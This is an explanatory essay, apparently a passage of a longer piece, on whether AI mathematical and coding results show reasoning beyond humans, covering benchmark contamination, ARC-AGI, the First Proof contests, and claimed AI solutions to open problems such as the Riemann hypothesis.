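It also doesn't apply when nobody needs to know the answer in advance. The rules of Go decide who wins, so AlphaGo Zero needed no answer key. In optimisation tasks, a program measures how good each solution is, so a model can keep improving past the best human result. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which tests how much models can speed up numerical programs.

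A computer can also check answers to some unsolved mathematical problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 such problems, each an open conjecture to prove or disprove. A model that solves one has found an answer no person had published. How much that reveals about its reasoning depends on how many people had seriously tried to solve the problem, and for how long.

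## Which tests take away the advantage of knowledge?

A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, but it may still draw on more of the surrounding literature than the mathematicians who tried to solve it. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to remove the advantage models get from their training data. Some change familiar questions or set puzzles that need hardly any knowledge. Others collect theorems whose proofs are still unpublished, or train models only on old text.

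### Questions a model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises scores by letting the model recall material from that particular test, rather than by giving it broad knowledge of a subject such as chemistry.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, is a well-documented example. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem that somebody reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The projects and their original fixes are public, and many AI developers train their models on such code.

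OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, over 15 turns of conversation, to find out what they remembered. All three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to produce the problem description and the fix. The models had clearly seen some of the tasks in training, though we can't tell from this how much it raised their scores.

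Many of the tasks were also unfair. OpenAI picked 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Of these, at least 59.4% had serious flaws. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description. The tests for one task required a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who fixed the problem properly but chose another name would fail.

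Such flaws can reveal contamination. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set, so a programmer who had never seen the fixes could score at most about 84%, apart from lucky guesses. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, together worth 6 points. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced that parameter.

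Changing a question can reveal that a model has memorised the answer. Suppose a textbook asks how long two pumps take to fill a tank together if they take 3 and 6 hours alone. Together they fill 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the tank per hour, so the answer is 2 hours. If the pumps take 4 and 12 hours instead, the same method gives 3 hours, but a model that only remembered the answer would still give 2. A harder version keeps the original numbers but has the second pump empty the tank. The tank then gains 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 per hour and takes 6 hours to fill, so a model that still added the rates would also get it wrong.

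Mirzadeh and colleagues made changes like these to primary-school arithmetic problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Scores fell by up to 65% when they added an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues altered harder problems so that the original method no longer worked, and the score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 points.

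Those models are now out of date, and a drop in scores on altered problems doesn't always mean that a model had been relying on memory. The altered problems may be harder. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test people on both versions as well. A model can also still use most of its knowledge on altered problems. If it passes, it has learned the method as well as the answer, as a good student would, but it may have learned the method from thousands of similar problems.

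### Puzzles that need almost no knowledge

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to remove the advantage of knowledge by giving every puzzle its own rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the first grid might contain several blue shapes, and the second only the shapes that enclose a hole, recoloured red. A child could follow this rule once someone explained it, and having read a lot of science doesn't help anyone find it.

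| Test | People | AI in earlier tests | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% on average | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (OpenAI's own figure) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solve every environment | 0.50% (best model at the March 2026 launch) | 62.7% with the standard setup, 99.9% with OpenAI's context management |

The low scores of 2025 were good evidence that AI's successes came from breadth of knowledge. OpenAI's o1 had already outscored people with PhDs on GPQA, and o3 had a Codeforces rating that few people reach, yet o3 solved only 3% of grid puzzles on which members of the public averaged 60%. A general ability to reason should have carried over better to simple puzzles. The pattern made more sense if models had learned a very large number of facts and methods, and did badly when none of them applied. Part of the gap may have arisen because people see the grids as pictures,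 while a language model usually receives them as rows of digits.

This argument no longer works for the newest models. Sixteen months after o3 scored 3.0%, GPT-6 Astra did much better than the average person. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, warns that self-reported scores are often based on different puzzles and prompts from other scores. But these differences could not plausibly explain a rise from 3% to 95%.

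It is less clear how GPT-6 Astra became so good at these puzzles. They are well suited to outcome training because a program can generate similar puzzles in large numbers and check the answers cell by cell. A model that had practised on enough of them would meet fewer unfamiliar rules, and its score would again depend partly on experience that the public didn't have.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how far a system gets and how few actions it needs compared with people. GPT-6 Astra's two scores are from the same day, and only the software around the model was different. The standard setup is the same for every developer, while the other uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the record of earlier steps that the model can still see.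 These features added 37 points, which suggests that the model's main difficulty in the standard setup was keeping track of a long game.

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a model reasons better than experts. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people, so the pooled human score is 100%, although the average is 60%. Those people were members of the public who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles. High ARC scores remove a reason to think that models can't handle unfamiliar problems, but they can't show whether a model has overtaken the best people, because the puzzles are too easy for those people.

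### Theorems with unpublished proofs

Research mathematics provides harder problems, but knowledge can again give AI an advantage. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that AI systems now search the literature so well that it is difficult to tell whether they solved a problem or found the solution. In February 2026, these 11 mathematicians released ten questions from their own current research. Most were lemmas, minor theorems that help to prove a larger one. The mathematicians had answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, which they believed had never appeared in public. They posted encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions, with internet searches allowed.

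According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, public models produced confident proofs of all ten statements when the organisers tested them, but only two proofs were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two statements turned out to exist already. A sketch of the proof for another question was also online, in an archived copy of an author's website, but the models could not fill in the gaps. So two of the ten questions were contaminated even though the organisers had tried to avoid this.

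Unreleased systems did better. About five of OpenAI's proofs and six by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, appeared to be correct after further checking, though experts disagreed about one of the six (Scientific American, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Together the two systems solved as many as eight problems, at least partly. If all of those solutions hold up, both systems solved three of the same problems (5 + 6 − 8 = 3). OpenAI's models worked with "expert feedback" from human mathematicians, while Google said that nobody had intervened. The organisers could not verify either account.

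For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave four publicly available systems ten new problems and 24 hours to solve them without human help. The systems could fetch published papers. Thirty specialists then graded 39 solutions, at least two specialists per solution, without knowing which system had written which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning repairs that an expert could make without further checking.

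| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and Momus are harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have its work checked and revised. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT alone and solved one more problem. Its lead might have been two problems, but errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering one that ChatGPT solved. Momus also had technical faults. Some verdicts were close, so Scientific American credits ProofCouncil with six or seven solutions and ChatGPT with four or five.

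These problems were probably harder for AI than typical lemmas. Before the test, the authors gave them to several ordinary models for up to 30 minutes each, and the models solved none of the ten. Selecting problems that models fail lowers the first scores, as it did with Humanity's Last Exam.

### What the First Proof graders noticed

Withholding the answers did not remove the advantage of knowing the literature. Richard Schwartz wrote Problem 2 as a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025, after about four years of intermittent work. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the variant fairly quickly, and wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Several solutions copied his terms and labels without crediting him.

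The time a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. The people who wrote Problem 6, a statement about lattices, estimated that they had put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind it. ChatGPT wrote an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth thought he had spent a third of his working time for two weeks on Problem 4, which concerns the geometry of four-dimensional boxes, yet no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT's attempted proof cited a theorem from one of Guth's papers that would have settled the problem at once, but the paper contains no such theorem.

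*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes a possible explanation from Lauren Williams, one of the organisers. She thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, in subject or in the ideas they needed. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said some attempts lacked one last unexpected idea, while others had the right plan but failed in the details. The graders also found that solutions often explained routine steps at length but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes stating that it followed from "standard arguments".

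Broad knowledge should have helped with Problem 3 but didn't. The problem is to determine when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones is likely enough to reach its average. The authors' main idea was to link it to an almost 40-year-old conjecture in another part of mathematics, and they remarked that spotting the link requires wide knowledge. All three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro missed it. ProofCouncil still passed, with a different partial answer that included a family of cases the graders considered new.

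The most impressive solution was to Problem 5, which asks whether an equation for heat flow with random noise can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The mathematicians who wrote it needed four to five weeks and "the right mix of people" to solve it, since some knew how to approach the proof and others how to make the necessary estimates. ProofCouncil took a different route and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three graders called its proof essentially flawless. Having both specialties in one system was surely an advantage, but nobody had published either route, so the system could not have adapted an existing solution, as the others did on Problem 2.

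First Proof has no human baseline, because no other specialists tried the problems under the same conditions as the AI systems. Its results therefore don't support the claim in the title of Castelvecchi's article that people outperform AI. A specialist in lattices who had only 24 hours for Problem 6 might well have failed. The results also don't show superhuman reasoning, because people had already solved every problem.

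In the third round, whose solutions came out in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The other three systems solved four, three and none. All of them again had 24 hours and a single attempt. The problems and grading scale were new, so the rise from six to nine is not an exact measure of progress, but the best system is already close to the maximum.

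A similar contest in number theory suggests that users of these systems may not need much expertise. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes ten research-level problems whose answers a computer can check numerically. Amateur mathematicians submitted some of the complete proofs.

### Models that have read only old text

A more thorough way to take away a model's knowledge is to train it only on text written up to a chosen date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model could not have read the answer or any of the later work that makes it easier to find. The researchers would already know the correct answer, which they would not with an open problem.

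Even a few modern sentences in the training text could spoil such a test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a model trained on historical text, and checks this and similar models for leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One check measures how well a model predicts descriptions of the events. The model's errors should rise for events after its cutoff date, and they did. In another, the model answers questions about each event. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can recall earlier events, since otherwise it may just have a poor memory.

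Passing these checks makes a model a fair subject for Hassabis's test, but it doesn't show that the model can discover anything. If the model then failed to find general relativity, the failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1913 than developers now use for pretraining, so a model trained only on that text would probably be weak at most things. Outcome training could make it stronger, but developers would need problems that don't reveal later physics. Teaching it to answer questions could also reveal later physics if modern people or models write the sample answers.

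A success would also need careful interpretation. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries lie on a narrow frontier of plausible conjectures, but that some false inventions lie there too. A model that proposed a thousand theories of gravity, including Einstein's, would deserve credit for the discovery only if it also had good reasons for preferring his.

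A weaker version of the test uses ordinary models and compares their performance on papers from before and after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with research tasks based on 30 papers and found that AI agents did worse on the newer ones. It concludes that current models are good at retrieving and combining knowledge but can't yet extend it reliably to new problems. But the sample is small, some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and the newer papers may have been harder for other reasons. The models may also have done well on the older papers partly because they remembered the results. In that case, their scores on the newer papers are the better estimate of what they can work out for themselves.

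## What have AI systems solved that no human had solved?

Unlike the problems in First Proof, an open problem is one that even the best person hasn't solved, so a model that solves it goes beyond Cunningham's super-strong level on that question. The solution counts only if it is correct and new, and the system found it without a person supplying the main idea.

The first widely noticed claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand questions. Weil deleted the post after Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had solved nothing new, but it had found the answers in published papers, which was useful because Bloom had not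 known of them.

### From one Erdős problem to ten results

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of Erdős's problems. The question is how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can have three such pairs if they form an equilateral triangle, and four points can have five if they form two such triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows barely faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+ε) for any ε above zero once *n* is large enough. The model disproved this. Understanding AI calls the problem the first somewhat famous one that a language model had resolved.

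The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. Epoch AI reports that a later version took 1.2 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Most of those lines were needed for a deep theorem that the proof relies on, which nobody had yet written in Lean. Mathematicians have since built on the result, and one group used it in work on a different conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

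The cycle double cover conjecture followed in July. It dates from the 1970s and concerns networks that stay connected if any single link is removed. It holds that one can always choose closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them, as every edge of a cube lies on exactly two of its faces.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, some of them full solutions and others substantial progress. One result gives, for any number of dimensions, the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten results would cost about $2,000 at its commercial prices. It said that the model produced the arguments. Employees prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote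 a Lean proof of each argument.

The announcement left out how many other problems the model had tried. Ten successes in 12 attempts would suggest much greater ability than ten in 1,000. Epoch AI's set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems avoids this difficulty because the list was fixed in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) within the fixed budget. That score probably understates its mathematical ability, since the model must also write each proof in Lean, which can be a large extra task, as the unit distance problem shows.

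### Two September results with disputed origins

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven "Millennium" problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. The institute accepts either a proof that flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them or an example of a flow that breaks down, with or without a smooth outside force.

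On 8 September, OpenAI announced an example with a force. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and check it in Lean, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay Institute said the problem was "apparently" solved, pending review. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports a cost of $15 million and says that 10,000 AI systems worked in parallel. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, so a proof found in a few days can still involve a very large search.

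The proof's route was not entirely the system's own. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, had posted proofs that some related fluid equations break down under a smooth force. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their approach to a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces.

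Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. People had already identified forced breakdown as a promising line of attack. That matters more for the imitation ceiling than the dispute over conduct and credit, because a system that starts from the right line of attack has less to discover.

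In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. They also relied heavily on language models, so their work doesn't show that people would have reached the result without them.

The other disputed result is in biology. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If so, people had made at least part of the discovery, and the absence of a published paper doesn't show that Claude made it first.

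### 372 problems in one release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of this computation at $100 to $1,000 per result, which is far too little to pay for thousands of agents.

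The headline success rate of about 9% includes partial solutions. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean versions of the proofs for 42%, while most descriptions of the release say only that "many" have them.

| | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
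| Full solution claimed | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Some of the Lean proofs may cover only special cases, so there could be fewer than 156 full solutions with a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, when nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI keeps a public log of corrections. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together 2.4% of the manuscripts. None of the three withdrawn proofs had a Lean version, according to Zvi (2026), who writes an AI newsletter. This error rate from the first four days is a minimum, because specialists may need months to read a hard paper.

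Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results in the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, there would be only an 86% chance that the conclusion had a sound proof.

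The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spread out. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The zeros that matter are inputs with a real part between 0 and 1 at which the function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that they all have real part exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out only zeros with real parts very close to 0 or 1, and the ranges they could exclude shrank as the imaginary part grew. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

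This limits how much the number of primes below *x* can differ from the standard estimate. Ignoring smaller factors, the error is at most about *x*^(7/8), and the Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to about *x*^(1/2). For example, there are roughly 10^38 primes below 10^40. The October result guarantees that the estimate is within about 10^35 of the true count, or one part in a thousand. The full hypothesis would guarantee that it is within about 10^20.

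This proof has a Lean version with a nine-line statement, and Leech and colleagues cite an independent replication. But the proof did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the paper for readability.

For most of the other results, people chose the problems and wrote the instructions. In the prompt, they told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". That may encourage a model to keep trying, but it gives no hint of a method. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained more help.

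Some of the problems had received serious human effort. The release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Zvi quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the claimed proof among 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone.

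The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. In September, the company said its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Leech and colleagues compare the October rate with an earlier figure of 45%. We can't tell how much of that difference comes from the problems' difficulty without knowing how OpenAI chose them each time.

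### What a Lean check establishes

Many of these proofs are too long for people to check quickly, so confidence in them rests largely on Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is a conventional program that follows its rules literally, unlike the statistical models whose work it checks. How confidently a language model writes therefore has no effect on whether its proof passes.

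But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone's Lean file defined "prime" as any whole number above 1. The proof would be trivial, because 10 = 2 + 8, 12 = 2 + 10, and so on. Lean would accept this proof, even though it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

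*Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025) announced code that compiled with no step marked as missing, but the code did not prove the hypothesis. A Lean proof can also fail to establish a result if the author added an unproved assumption as an axiom or if Lean's kernel has a bug.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a Lean proof, but no conventional paper. The proof had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

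The statement was the easiest part to trust because Alpöge had used the definition from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where other mathematicians had written it before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that earlier work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the proof targeted Mathlib's statement. He also found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it had not assumed the hypothesis as an extra axiom.

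The people checking the proof reduced the risk of a bug by using several programs. Sutherland ran two that other people had written independently of Lean's kernel, and both accepted the proof. On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the programs these groups used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The two groups also checked an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

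Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks, again without finding an error. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Rubinstein also checked the shorter of the two, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that the experts' checks have held up despite a widely shared claim of a flaw.

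The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but few theorems of this importance have been so poorly understood when accepted. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that no human understood the proof yet. With help from AI, Rubinstein has written a 265-page account of the ideas, but parts of it still lack readable proofs. Alpöge later admitted that his much-quoted remark that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages was a joke. The Clay Institute requires suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize.

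Lean also can't establish whether a proof is new, or who thought of it.

### How much of the Riemann proof was Claude's?

An earlier research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when Anthropic asked it to try, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Levent Alpöge's successful work with Claude took about six weeks. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces much of Alpöge's account, whose timeline begins with one of OpenAI's results on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

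Alpöge chose the direction, starting from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the objects behave like polynomials. Stepanov's method uses differentiation to count how many times a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in this way, so the method doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he steered Claude towards a setting where something similar might work for whole numbers.

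Claude then supplied much of what made the approach succeed. A chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts replaced repeated vanishing. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* transformations, or a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such moments and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them might make no sense.

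Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a newspaper report reproduced by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. We have only Alpöge's word for how the work was divided, though not for whether the proof is correct. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he made the announcement the day after the company's stock market debut. He admits that he doesn't understand the later steps, which makes it plausible that they came from Claude. But this doesn't show whether Claude would have found the approach without him, or with a less able mathematician.

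A person working without AI may also have been close. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a proof of a broader version of the hypothesis. Masullo's former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, had been reading the draft for months. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, another Stanford mathematician, published the draft on his blog. Vakil described it as "all human, with no AI" and said it was looking good so far (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026).

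The 940-page draft is not yet a proof. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Conrad called the approach credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said the paper was not ready to submit.

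### Which cases reach the super-strong level

Any list of open problems favours AI in one respect, because it leaves out every question people have already answered. Humans' combined score is therefore automatically 0%, and a single correct solution beats it. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam had the opposite effect. A new team of mathematicians working through OpenAI's 4,000 problems would probably solve some too, especially ones that few people had tried.

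| Case | Beyond the super-strong level? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | No | People had published the answers |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Yes | Little, as others have built on the proof |
| Ten results, August | Yes, for the full solutions | Unknown number of failed attempts |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Very probably | People had developed the line of attack |
| Enzyme system, September | Not established | The Copenhagen group's earlier findings |
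| 372 problems, October | Yes, for full solutions with a sound proof | Many lack a complete Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Yes, for Alpöge and Claude together | Alpöge chose the approach |

The October release is the best evidence that a system can solve previously unsolved problems without much steering, because most of the results came from one procedure applied to thousands of problems. Even if half of the claimed full solutions failed, more than 100 would remain.

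The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence about difficulty. Many of the best mathematicians had tried to prove it over 167 years, so a shortage of time or attempts can't explain their failure. Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had suggested about five weeks earlier that a proof might come around 2050. But Claude could draw on far more of mathematics than any one person could, and on new results that AI systems had produced that autumn.

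If Masullo completes the proof in his draft, he will have shown that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI, given about 12 years. Claude's contribution would then be evidence of extraordinary speed and range, but not of superhuman reasoning in the strict sense. If the draft fails, no one will yet have proved the hypothesis without AI.

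## Are these solutions new reasoning or recombinations of known methods?

Alpöge describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a descendant of an argument from 1969. Nearly every proof builds on earlier arguments, so the dispute about AI mathematics is largely about how much a system must add for its work to count as new reasoning. Recombination means solving a problem by joining existing ideas from separate parts of the literature. A system that has read everything should be good at this, and might be good at little else. Specialists have now analyzed several of the AI proofs in detail, and the one they understand best comes from OpenAI's August release.

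### How the soficity proof works

In mathematics, a group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Its multiplication table lists the result of following one move with another. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can reproduce every finite piece of its table to any desired accuracy. The shuffles may break the table's rules for a small share of the cards, but the shuffles for any two different moves must put almost every card in different places.

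The whole numbers under addition are an easy example of a sofic group. If a million cards are in a circle, the number *n* can stand for moving every card *n* places round. Moving 3 places and then 5 is the same as moving 8, and different numbers give different moves as long as the piece of the table contains only small numbers. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody found a group that wasn't sofic.

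OpenAI's model constructed one. The Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics institute in Budapest, traces the proof to two theorems about groups with "property (T)", a kind of rigidity. Both theorems treat the shuffles as a network in which each card is a point, linked to the places where a few chosen shuffles send it. An expander is a network so well connected that separating any large part of it requires cutting many links.

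In 2016, Gábor Kun, who works at the institute, proved that the network for a group with property (T) splits into separate expanders after a negligible change. In 2019, Kun and Andreas Thom showed that if the network forms a single expander, any second group whose moves commute with the first group's (they can be made in either order) must pass a stricter test than soficity. The version used here, called LEF, requires that for any finite piece of the group's table, some finite group copies it exactly.

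The 2016 theorem gives many expanders and the 2019 theorem needs one, so they don't fit together directly. The model closed this gap with a new statement about three groups. A large group *G* contains a smaller one, Γ, and both have property (T). Together with Γ, a few extra moves generate all of *G*, and each of them carries Γ into a part of itself. A third group inside *G*, called *J*, commutes with Γ and shares only the do-nothing move with it, and one of the extra moves carries *J* into Γ. The proof then goes as follows:

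1. Suppose that *G* is sofic, so that shuffles imitate it.
2. Kun's theorem splits the network for Γ into expanders.
3. A new argument matches these expanders with one another and extracts a single one.
4. The theorem of Kun and Thom then implies that *J* is LEF.
5. But the model chose Thompson's group *V* as *J*, and *V* is not LEF. So *G* cannot be sofic.

The last step works because *V* is infinite and a finite list of rules determines it completely. If a finite group matched enough of *V*'s multiplication table, it would satisfy all those rules and therefore contain an image of *V*. But *V* is "simple", which means that any image of it is either a full copy or a single element. A finite group can't contain a full copy because *V* is infinite, and a single element would not reproduce the table.

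The model also had to find a *G* that meets all the conditions, and it used a group of matrices over the binary Leavitt algebra. Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, calls this a clever choice. Groups like Thompson's naturally contain such shrinking copies of themselves but almost never have property (T), while the matrix groups contain the copies and also have property (T). Two papers from 2004 had already connected Leavitt algebras with Thompson's groups, and one from 2010 had shown that the matrix groups have property (T).

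### Patience or creativity?

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* credits the result to the model's "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than any profound leap. It also quotes Thom, who called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Henry Bradford read an early version of the proof with Fournier-Facio. He wrote in a letter, excerpted in AInauten's *Surprising AI breakthroughs raise soul-searching questions for mathematicians*, that recent AI breakthroughs are clever recombination without truly novel theory.

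Fournier-Facio thinks the novelty lies more in the statement about the three groups than in its proof. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the statement, but they might never have thought of it. The 2019 theorem has countless possible strengthenings, many false and many others true but useless. He says AI models "get to throw things at the wall and see what sticks".

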